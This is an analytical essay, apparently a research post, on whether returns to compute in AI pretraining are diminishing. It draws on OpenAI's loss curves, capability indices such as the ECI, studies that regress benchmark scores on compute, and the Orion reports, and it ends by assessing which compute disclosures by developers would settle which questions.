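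At a ratio of 1,000, the table's exponents are all below 0.07, while most published fits with a floor give exponents between 0.10 and 0.20. The difference has several possible explanations. The exponent may be lower for OpenAI's code than for web text. Effective compute may have grown much less than 1,000-fold, which would be the case if OpenAI's recipes improved more slowly than the industry estimates suggest. Or the floor may be high. At this ratio, it would have to be between 0.61 and 0.71 to give an exponent between 0.10 and 0.20.

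OpenAI's next models could narrow this down even if OpenAI doesn't disclose compute. If one of them reaches 0.68, the bottom of the range Pachocki expects to enter, the floor must be below 0.68. A 1,000-fold ratio between GPT-4 and the mathematics model would then imply an exponent below 0.153.

### The flat years

OpenAI's loss fell very slowly between GPT-4 and early 2026, but the losses alone can't show whether pretraining had nearly run out of gains or effective compute was growing slowly. With a loss of 0.90 and a floor of 0.5, a fall of 0.022 a year means that g × ln G is 0.055, where g is the scaling exponent and G is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If effective compute was growing twelvefold a year, as industry-wide estimates suggest, the exponent was only 0.022. If the exponent was 0.178, as in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, effective compute was growing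 by only 36% a year.

GPT-4.5 helps explain the flat trend a little because it was an exception. OpenAI released it in the middle of this period, and it reached 0.876 with an estimated 3 to 12 times GPT-4's compute, so additional compute was still lowering the loss when OpenAI used it. GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level, and thezvi notes that GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the loss stayed flat partly because OpenAI went back to smaller training runs.

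Loss fell by only 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. That is 0.07 per tenfold increase in compute if GPT-4.5 used 3 times as much compute as GPT-4, the lower estimate, and 0.03 if it used 12 times as much, the higher one. OpenAI later reached a loss of 0.76, so the floor must be below that, and the scaling exponent between the two models is at most 0.23 with the lower estimate and 0.10 with the higher. The higher estimate comes from hardware and is probably the better one, and it puts returns at or below the bottom of the published range. If OpenAI's recipe also improved between the two models, part of the fall came from that, and the returns to scale were even lower.

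Raschka took OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining "is not plateauing", which he says he had been arguing since 2025. He thinks pretraining had merely become boring while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. The chart confirms that loss could fall a good deal further, but it is weaker support for what he was saying in 2025, when OpenAI's regular models were hardly better at prediction than GPT-4. Continued improvement also doesn't show whether returns are diminishing, so he is right to want the same plot against training FLOPs.

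### How much faster effective compute would have to grow

Suppose, as a simple case, that returns stayed constant through the 2026 break, with loss linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so that every tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same amount. For the slope to become seven times as steep, the logarithm of effective compute would have to grow seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing 1.5-fold a year before the break, it would have to grow 1.5^7, or about 17-fold, a year afterward.

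The required growth depends heavily on how fast effective compute was growing before. The last column gives the total increase at the new rate over nine months, roughly the time from February to November 2026.

| Yearly growth before the break | Fall in loss per tenfold | Yearly growth after the break | Growth in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 0.28 | 3.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 0.12 | 17-fold | 8.4-fold |
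| 2-fold | 0.07 | 128-fold | 38-fold |
| 3-fold | 0.05 | 2,200-fold | 320-fold |
| 12-fold | 0.02 | 36 million-fold | 460,000-fold |

The last row is impossible in practice. If OpenAI's effective compute had followed the industry trend of twelvefold a year before 2026, constant returns could not explain what came after. So either OpenAI's effective compute grew much more slowly than the trend during the flat years, or something other than effective compute changed in 2026, or both.

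METR's range for the change in slope also makes a large difference. If growth starts at 1.5-fold a year, a slope 4 times as steep requires fivefold growth a year, and one 10 times as steep requires 58-fold.

A power law with a floor requires compute growth to speed up more than the linear case does. Suppose the typical loss was 0.90 before the break and 0.80 after it, with a floor of 0.5. The reducible loss has fallen from 0.40 to 0.30, so each tenfold increase in compute now lowers the loss by a quarter less than before. For the slope to become seven times as steep, the logarithm of effective compute must grow 9.3 times as fast, so growth of 1.5-fold a year would have to become 44-fold a year.

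### A stall followed by a catch-up

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had exactly this kind of sudden jump. By this account, the company had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to METR's break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had far more computing capacity by then than its last successful pretraining runs had used, and gw thinks it used the surplus in a few quick steps up in scale.

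gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same base, produced one of the mathematical results, which would put five to six months between it and Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for another run, or several overlapping ones.

The size of the jump is plausible too. Two years of research at a threefold efficiency gain per year would multiply effective compute by 9. If OpenAI's base models before the break used between one and three times GPT-4's compute, going up to 10^27 FLOP would multiply it by another 16 to 48. Together, these would increase effective compute roughly 140 to 430 times, enough to cover every row of the table up to about threefold growth before the break.

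Whether constant returns fit depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. If it used three times as much as GPT-4, its return of 0.07 per tenfold increase in compute is close to the table's twofold row, and a 38-fold jump would be enough. If it used 12 times as much, its return of 0.03 implies that effective compute was growing about fivefold a year before the break. Constant returns would then require a jump of nearly 5,000 times in nine months, at least ten times what gw's account can easily explain. In that case, GPT-4.5 was probably a disappointing run for its size, or OpenAI's newer recipes get more out of each increase in scale than its old ones did.

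gw doesn't claim that the catch-up story is definitely true, only that it is the null hypothesis to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of the analysis. Some of the support for it is thin, since it rests on an executive's description of his own company's model and on what gw calls common knowledge. But METR's later comparison with Anthropic fits it well. A stall at OpenAI explains why only OpenAI's curve went flat, and a general failure of pretraining does not. Of the explanations available, it seems the most likely one for the break.

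It also affects forecasts, because a catch-up ends once the backlog is gone. Loss fell by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and late summer 2026, when the mathematics model's base would have been ready on gw's timeline. That averages 0.043 a year, about a quarter of METR's slope after the break. OpenAI would take under five months to go from 0.76 to 0.70 at the steeper rate, but nearly a year and a half at the long-run average.

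Someone who expects the steep slope to last needs a reason for effective compute to keep growing so fast. Pachocki suggests one, an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining that could come as soon as 2027. These would be advances in algorithms. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus wrote, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If both are right, the curve could stay steep for some time, and an outsider who attributed the whole fall in loss to larger training runs would greatly overestimate the returns to scale.

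### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how the company measured it. One of his objections is that OpenAI tests its models on code, which developers have emphasized more in training newer models. Loss on code could then fall quickly while prediction of other text improved much less. The concern is realistic, because Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix among the things developers still have to work out.

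A rough calculation suggests that a mix with more code could explain some of the fall, but not most of it. Suppose OpenAI doubled the number of code tokens, only code tokens helped with predicting code, and Besiroglu and colleagues' data exponent of 0.366 applied. The part of the loss due to limited data would shrink by 22%. With 0.40 of reducible loss, about half of it due to limited data, the total loss would fall by about 0.04. The observed fall, from around 0.90 to 0.76, is more than three times that.

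In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models, which ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He used three datasets each for web text, code and a miscellaneous group. He adjusted for tokenizers and used only text written after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which none of them could have seen in training. Losses on the three groups were strongly correlated, so he concluded that the emphasis on code doesn't matter much.

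That is reassuring about code as a test in general, but only partly answers Ord. When models differ more than a hundredfold in size, the larger ones will usually predict everything better, so the correlation will be high even if some developers have lowered their models' loss on code by several hundredths more than on prose. Ivanov also found that losses on single datasets did not always track one another as closely as the groups did, and OpenAI's test text comes from a single codebase. OpenAI's losses on ordinary prose for the same models would provide a direct check.

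thezvi also raises the concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k for GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so its tokens tend to be longer and therefore harder to predict. If the tokens in OpenAI's code became 3% longer on average, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.937 with the new tokenizer.

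An uncorrected tokenizer change of this kind would hide progress in the flat years. With a correction, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be 0.061 instead of 0.034, and the cap on the exponent between them, with 12 times the compute, would rise from 0.10 to 0.17, so GPT-4.5 would no longer look like a disappointment. The tokenizer can't explain the steep fall in 2026, however, unless OpenAI changed it again around the time of the break and made tokens shorter.

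OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Small samples make losses noisy, but all the models are tested on the same text, so an unusually difficult file raises all their losses, and its effect mostly cancels in a comparison between two models. Suppose the difference between two models' losses on a token has a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if the test set contained only 1,000 independent tokens, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.016. Noise of that size could easily obscure the gap of 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3, but not a fall of about 0.15.

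thezvi doubts that the shape is an artefact, while allowing that it could be. That seems right for the steep part of the curve, which is too large for any one of these problems to explain. The flat part is much less secure, because a 3% change in token length would be enough to nearly double the apparent progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

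## Using benchmark scores in place of loss

Anyone with access to a released model can run a benchmark on it, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Outsiders can't measure pretraining loss as easily, because companies sell the finished model and rarely offer the base model. Benchmark scores are also closer to what most people want to know, and they allow comparisons between companies, which the two published loss curves don't. Most outside arguments about returns to scale therefore rest on benchmark scores. But nobody knows how much improvement a point on a benchmark represents, so rescaling the scores can make steady progress look like a slowdown, or hide a real one.

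### The same gains on three scales

Suppose every tenfold increase in compute raises a model's log-odds of answering correctly by 1. If p is the share of questions the model gets right, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% corresponds to 0 and 73% to 1. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Compute | Log-odds | Score | Gain in percentage points | Errors divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | – | – |
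| 10 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 1.08 |
| 100 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.86 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 2.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 2.51 |

Each tenfold increase adds the same amount in log-odds. In percentage points, the gains grow until the score passes 50% and then shrink, so someone who started tracking scores at 10,000 units would see only diminishing returns. In the last column, returns increase throughout, because each tenfold increase removes a larger share of the remaining errors than the one before. That column may be the most relevant for a user who has to check every answer.

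Some slowdowns appear on all three scales. CSET cited programming pass rates of 65%, 75% and 80%, for budgets rising tenfold each time, as sharply diminishing returns. The pass rate rose by 10 points and then 5, its log-odds rose by 0.48 and then 0.29, and the error rate fell by 29% and then 20%. CSET's conclusion is therefore fairly robust to the choice of scale, although some other scale could still make the two gains equal.

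### How multiple-choice scoring hides improvement

Even with a sensible scale, individual benchmark scores can follow compute much less closely than loss does. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained one reason in a 2024 paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the three wrong ones 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The remaining 0.80 goes to text that isn't one of the options. The correct option is the most likely of the four, with half of their combined probability, so the model scores a point.

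Suppose a larger model assigns the correct option a probability of 0.20 and the wrong ones 0.24, 0.04 and 0.02. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 2.30 to 1.61. But the correct option's share of the total probability on the four options has dropped to 40%, and the model picks the wrong option with probability 0.24. The larger model has learned what kind of answer the question calls for, but not yet which one is right.

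Schaeffer and colleagues found that compute was most closely linked to the probability a model gives the correct answer, less closely to that answer's share of the probability among the options, and least closely to whether it ranked first. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how probability moves among a few specific wrong answers, which loss on the correct text does not measure.

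Two papers from 2025 disagree about how much this matters in practice. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by fitting scores directly to compute. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the negative logarithm of accuracy fell as a simple power law in compute on several popular benchmarks. This direct fit extrapolated better than predicting loss and then converting it to accuracy, because errors in the two steps compound.

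The two findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training recipe and used models of up to 17 billion parameters, so their models differed in little besides scale. An outsider comparing public releases can't control the recipe. Averaging over many questions helps, since the movements among wrong answers partly cancel, but it doesn't remove differences between recipes.

### Shared capability axes and the ECI

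Averaging over many benchmarks helps further. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced observational scaling laws, which use existing public models instead of training new ones. They applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores from about 100 models. A few axes captured nearly all the variation, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others.

Within a family of models trained the same way, a model's position on these axes rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues converted positions on the axes into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve, the same shape that converted log-odds into percentages in the table above. An analyst can therefore estimate how benchmark scores will change with scale without access to a developer's private training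 runs, but still needs to know how much compute was used to train the models in the fit.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a single axis. Its purpose is to track progress for longer than any one benchmark can, since, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

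C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a percentage. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two are 3 units apart.

Software estimates every C, D and α together from all the available scores, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they were tested on. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. A model's index can shift slightly when new results for other models are added.

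The scores alone don't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every C and every D doesn't change any predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving α. Epoch AI fixes the starting point and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5 scored 2.7 in an earlier version of the index.

### Why constant returns have no natural unit

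An arbitrary zero and unit would not matter much for comparing gains. Celsius has both, yet a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is the same size as one from 30 to 40. Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear in this way, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The distances between models on the ECI scale depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. If the top of the scale were stretched, so that the strongest models moved further apart, and each benchmark's curve were reshaped to match, the predicted scores would be identical. Only the requirement that all the curves share one shape rules out the stretched scale, and the essay argues that this requirement is dubious for real benchmarks. Without it, the scores establish the order of the models but not the distances between them. A claim that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same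 number of ECI points therefore depends partly on the choice of a logistic curve.

Ruan and colleagues' axes have the same weakness. The team also expressed a model's capability as the compute that a reference family, such as Meta's Llama 2, would need to match it. By definition, this unit makes returns to compute constant for the reference family.

The essay concedes that changing the curve would leave the broad picture of progress much the same. The choice of benchmarks in an index may matter more. Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, according to 机器之心, and 162.5 on Epoch AI's version. For o3, the scores are 149 and 147.1. The gain from o3 to Fable 5 is therefore about 21 points on Anthropic's index and 15 on Epoch AI's. Part of the difference comes from Anthropic testing its own models in their best internal setup.

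A model's time horizon is METR's estimate of how long a human expert takes on tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. Progress looks different in time horizons than in ECI points, even though hours seem like a natural unit, with a true zero and the same meaning everywhere. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so constant gains in ECI points are exponential gains in hours. The essay points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719, so measured in minutes, one version update added more than all previous AI research combined.

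Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids that conclusion, but equal steps on the log scale still may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

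Loss has a natural unit because it measures how many bits a model needs to encode a text. Returns in loss are therefore well defined, but they are not the same as returns in capability.

### Regressions of scores on compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and relates their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test spanning many subjects, to training compute calculated with the 6ND formula. It corrects the scores for guessing, converts them to log-odds, and adjusts for release period and developer.

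A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79 (standard error 0.19), enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Models from the last period matched first-period models trained with 7.5 times as much compute, a gain of about 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, combined that index with compute data and estimated a sixfold yearly gain. Part of the difference may be because Mertens and colleagues credit some improvements to particular developers, the "secret sauce" of their title, rather than to shared progress.

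The study also splits the models from ten major developers at the median compute. A tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds among the 61 models below the median, but only 0.47 among the 61 above it. This is the closest the study comes to direct evidence of diminishing returns, since the usual flattening of scores near 100% should not appear on a log-odds scale.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the paper relies on LifeArchitect.ai's estimates of size and data for large closed models. Random errors in the resulting compute estimates flatten the fitted slope, and it is flatter still if the estimates are too high for the largest models. The paper puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is nearly six times the top of the range Epoch AI estimated from hardware and over 60 times the figure in Epoch AI's model list. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant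 change in the returns to compute over time, and their main results held when they left out the models from LifeArchitect.ai.

The same figure affects the paper's best-known conclusion, that scale explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. The paper attributes a gain of 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the developers, and a loss of 1.3 to GPT-4.5 doing worse than its compute predicted. If GPT-4.5 used 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the middle of Epoch AI's hardware range, then with the same coefficient compute would contribute about 2.0 and the penalty would shrink to about 0.4. Scale would still be the biggest factor, but GPT-4.5 would no longer look especially inefficient.

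The sample of 809 models also contains less information than its size suggests, because most are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. The researchers found token counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 of the models on their main source, a Hugging Face leaderboard. The compute figures also leave out any teacher models, so developers that use distillation appear to use less compute than they do. Microsoft's estimated advantage over small developers was 60-fold, while DeepSeek's was only 2.3-fold.

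Using model families with published sizes avoids guesswork about compute. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens each, so their training compute is proportional to their size. In Epoch AI's data, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the ECI by 10.1 points, and going from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by 3.5. Those gains are about 11 and 5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

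The apparent halving of returns is weak evidence about scaling in general, because Meta increased only model size and held the data fixed, which produces diminishing returns under any of the standard formulas. The 90% intervals for the two larger models also overlap, at 120.1 to 127.3 and 124.7 to 130.8. Comparing ECI scores within one family therefore avoids errors in compute but is still too imprecise to measure a change in returns.

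### Reinforcement learning separates loss from scores

Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because their data did not include the compute used for thinking. The table combines OpenAI's published losses with both versions of the index to show how much difference reasoning models make.

| Model | Loss of base model | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
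| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss barely changed while the index rose by 22 points on Anthropic's version and 18 on the public one. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own text, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Open models provide a check that doesn't depend on company loss figures. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so the two have the same pretraining loss. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7, so the later training added about 6.6 points.

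Regressing the index on total compute without allowing for changes in the kind of training would give an absurdly high estimate of returns. Suppose o3 used the same pretraining compute as GPT-4o plus another 10% for reinforcement learning (an invented figure). An 18-point gain for a 1.1-fold increase in compute would be about 440 points per tenfold increase. But the gain comes from the change in the kind of training, and using the extra 10% for more pretraining would not have the same effect.

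Frontier scores began rising faster at the same time. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Its report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as those without reasoning. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working machine learning code without tools. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

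The essay on the missing y-axis offers another explanation for some of this. Benchmarks introduced from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the kind of multi-step reasoning that the new models are good at. If developers and benchmark designers shifted toward such reasoning at the same time, the index could have sped up more than general ability did. The same-base comparison with DeepSeek shows that reasoning training produced a real improvement, but it is less certain how much general progress sped up.

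### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord estimated from OpenAI's o1 charts that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy on a mathematics contest about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking compute.

His conclusion holds in log-odds as well as in percentage points. Each tenfold increase in compute added 0.69 log-odds when used for reinforcement learning and 1.39 when used for thinking. OpenAI's later chart, which covers a 10,000-fold increase from an early o1 to o3, implies 0.76 per tenfold increase for reinforcement learning. Returns per tenfold increase were therefore roughly constant, but each equal gain in log-odds required ten times as much compute as the one before.

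Ord then expressed this result in terms of pretraining compute. Earlier research suggested that a thousandfold increase in thinking compute improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, the typical increase from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, it takes a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to get the same improvement. Such a large requirement is not surprising, because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to get it. The essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts this with the period from GPT-1 to GPT-4, when OpenAI scaled pretraining compute by a factor of a million.

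The millionfold figure is the weakest part of the argument. The conversion rate between thinking and training came partly from experiments on a board game, and the comparison between thinking and reinforcement learning comes from one company's charts of one contest. Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to use longer thinking, so some of the gain on the thinking chart would not exist without that training.

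Multiplying reinforcement learning compute many times over also adds little to total compute while reinforcement learning is a tiny share of it, as it was at first. During that period the returns on money spent were excellent, which fits the rapid rise of the index. Ord's figures imply a serious constraint only once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining. The ECI frontier still rose in a straight line until at least June 2026, but this is compatible with his figures because developers were improving their recipes and base models over the same period.

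### Why loss broke its trend and the indices did not

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, did not start rising faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI. Techkoll summarizes a possible explanation for the mismatch, which METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published in a short note on December 5.

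The researchers suggest that a model's score depends on both how well the base model predicts each token and how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens, for example by planning, checking its work and trying again. Pretraining loss measures only token prediction, while the benchmarks in both indices let models write as much as they need. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of output tokens before 2026 and more in token prediction afterward, the indices could rise steadily while loss stayed flat and then dropped.

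This fits the flat years well, since GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ almost entirely in what happens after pretraining. It fits 2026 less well. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and the public ECI rose by about 13 points, or 165 points per unit of loss. At that rate, the recent fall in loss of 0.156 a year should alone have added about 26 points a year, nearly twice the frontier's total growth of 14.

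Slower progress in using output tokens could not close that gap alone, so a given fall in loss must also add fewer index points than it used to. One plausible reason is that a reasoning model can already work out many answers that a better base model would know immediately, so the two kinds of improvement partly substitute for each other. Some of OpenAI's fall in loss may also be specific to its own code, or the index may compress differences among the strongest models. The note is a hypothesis, and METR says such notes receive less review than its research reports.

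The trends for individual companies give the hypothesis some support. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, which came at different times for the two companies. If so, changes in an index would mostly show when a company scaled up its later training, and changes in loss would mostly show when it improved pretraining. The dates don't fit this account exactly, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 7.6 points at constant loss as early as February 2025.

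### The Orion reports

The best-known claim that scaling had stopped working predates all of these figures. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next flagship model, code-named Orion, had disappointed some employees who tested it. Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it was not reliably better than GPT-4 at some tasks, including coding. A few days later, Bloomberg published a similar account that also described difficulties at Google and Anthropic.

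These were impressions of an unfinished model, along with some internal test results. The reports gave no loss or training compute, so readers could not tell how large an improvement to expect. GPT-4 used roughly 67 times the compute of GPT-3, based on the 6ND formula for GPT-3 and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, used an estimated 3 to 12 times as much as GPT-4. Even if returns had not diminished, and every tenfold increase in compute still brought the same gain, Orion's improvement should have been only about a quarter to three-fifths as large as GPT-4's.

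The Information also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that Orion matched GPT-4 with about 20% of its training complete. At the low compute estimate, Orion would have reached that level with 0.6 times GPT-4's compute, which is a good result. At the high estimate, it would have needed 2.4 times as much, despite two years of improvements in training methods. But a model partway through training does worse than one that has finished a run of that length, so even the high estimate doesn't clearly indicate a failure.

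The finished GPT-4.5 scored fairly well on the public ECI, reaching 137.6, which was 8.8 points above GPT-4o and 11.4 above the original GPT-4. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had been about 13 points. But GPT-4.5 faced strong competition from OpenAI's other models. o1 already scored 142.7, and two months after GPT-4.5 OpenAI released the much cheaper GPT-4.1, which scored 137.5. OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5.

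Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) said there were some reasons to think additional pretraining compute was returning much less than before. The published losses don't rule this out, because if the higher estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is right, its fall in loss was at or below the bottom of the usual range.

Orion may well have fallen short of its scaling law, but the evidence fits a problem with one company's training recipe better than a limit on pretraining. OpenAI's later base models have far lower losses, and Anthropic's loss curve shows no comparable stall. The employees' disappointment was probably genuine, but at the time an outsider could not have told whether the model did worse than the trend predicted or used too little additional compute to match the previous improvement.

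## What a developer could disclose, and what each disclosure would settle

If OpenAI had said in 2024 how many times GPT-4's compute it was using for Orion, readers could have judged whether the model was a disappointment, and they would have learned more from that ratio than they did from employees' impressions. Other disclosures would reveal much more to competitors, and those that reveal the most are not always the most useful for measuring returns to scale.

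The table lists six possible disclosures, roughly from least to most revealing, and what each would add if the developer has already published its models' losses on one text. The entries apply to a developer that changes its training recipe (the network design, training method and mix of text) between flagship models.

| Disclosure | Exponent | Floor | Efficiency growth | Shortfall against trend |
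|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratios between flagships | Mixed with efficiency growth | No | Mixed with the exponent | Only if the recipe stayed the same |
| Compute in ranges | Bounds on the same mixture | No | Bounds on the same mixture | Only a large one, if the recipe stayed the same |
| Normalised curve from one recipe | Yes | Roughly | Yes, with compute ratios | Yes, for models using that recipe |
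| Two recipes, each at two scales | Yes, given a floor | No | Yes, given a floor | No |
| Loss per byte on shared text | No | No | Only relative to other developers, with compute | No |
| N, D and C of every flagship | Mixed with efficiency growth | No | Mixed with the exponent | Shows how much comes from the split |

### Compute ratios and ranges

If a developer disclosed the ratio of two models' training compute, readers could use the models' published losses to calculate the improvement per tenfold increase in compute. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4.5 used 3 to 12 times GPT-4's compute, so the actual ratio would help show whether its training run was ordinary or poor. The ratio between GPT-4.5 and the model that reached a loss of 0.76 would help test gw's explanation of the 2026 break, which is that OpenAI caught up on two years of research and used surplus computing capacity. If the later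 model took only three times GPT-4.5's compute, the surplus mattered less than gw thinks and better recipes mattered more.

If a developer disclosed only the compute ratios between its models, rivals would learn how fast it is scaling up but not how much compute it uses. However, a reliable FLOP figure for any one model in the series would let them calculate the compute for all the others.

A developer could most easily manipulate a compute ratio by changing what counts as training, for instance by including reinforcement learning, which does not improve base-model loss. It could also give ratios only for pairs of models that make it look good. Both problems would be smaller if the developer published what it counts as training and gave a pretraining compute ratio for every flagship model.

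Disclosing compute as a range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, reveals the absolute scale but may reveal little about returns. Two models in neighboring tenfold ranges could differ in compute by almost nothing or by a factor of almost 100, so their losses put no upper limit on the exponent. Narrower ranges constrain the exponent better if the models are far enough apart. If each range spans a factor of 3.2, two models with one empty range between them differ in compute by a factor of 3.2 to 32, which leaves the exponent uncertain by a factor of 3.

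Unlike outside estimates, ranges put a known limit on the error. But the developer should choose the boundaries before seeing the results, since it could otherwise set one so that a disappointing model falls just below it.

### A normalised curve from one recipe

OpenAI published a scaling curve for GPT-4 with compute expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers can estimate the exponent and, less precisely, the floor from such a curve. They can also use it to measure efficiency growth without any FLOP figures.

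Suppose a developer publishes this curve for its old recipe, where x is compute relative to its old flagship:

L = 0.60 + 0.30·x^(−0.15)

The old flagship has x = 1 and a loss of 0.90. A later model, with a new recipe, reaches 0.76 on the same text. The old recipe would have needed

x = (0.30/0.16)^(1/0.15) ≈ 66

times the old flagship's compute to get there, so effective compute grew 66-fold. If the developer also says that the new model took 20 times as much actual compute, better efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3.

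As usual, the result depends on an uncertain floor. A curve with a floor of 0.50 and an exponent of 0.1125 has the same height and slope at the old flagship, but it implies that effective compute grew 46-fold and efficiency only 2.3-fold. Runs over a wide range of compute would help to distinguish the two curves.

Competitors would learn how steeply the developer's loss falls with compute, but not how to achieve the same rate. OpenAI accepted that drawback in 2023. To prevent selective reporting, the developer would have to include every run in the planned series and give the fitted values, which OpenAI left out.

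### Old and new recipes at two scales

A fixed-recipe curve shows how loss changes with scale for one recipe. To find out whether a new recipe helps more at large scale, a developer has to train both the old and new recipes at small and large scale. The losses below are invented.

| | 1 unit of compute | 100 units | Fall from more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 2.100 | 1.931 | 0.169 |
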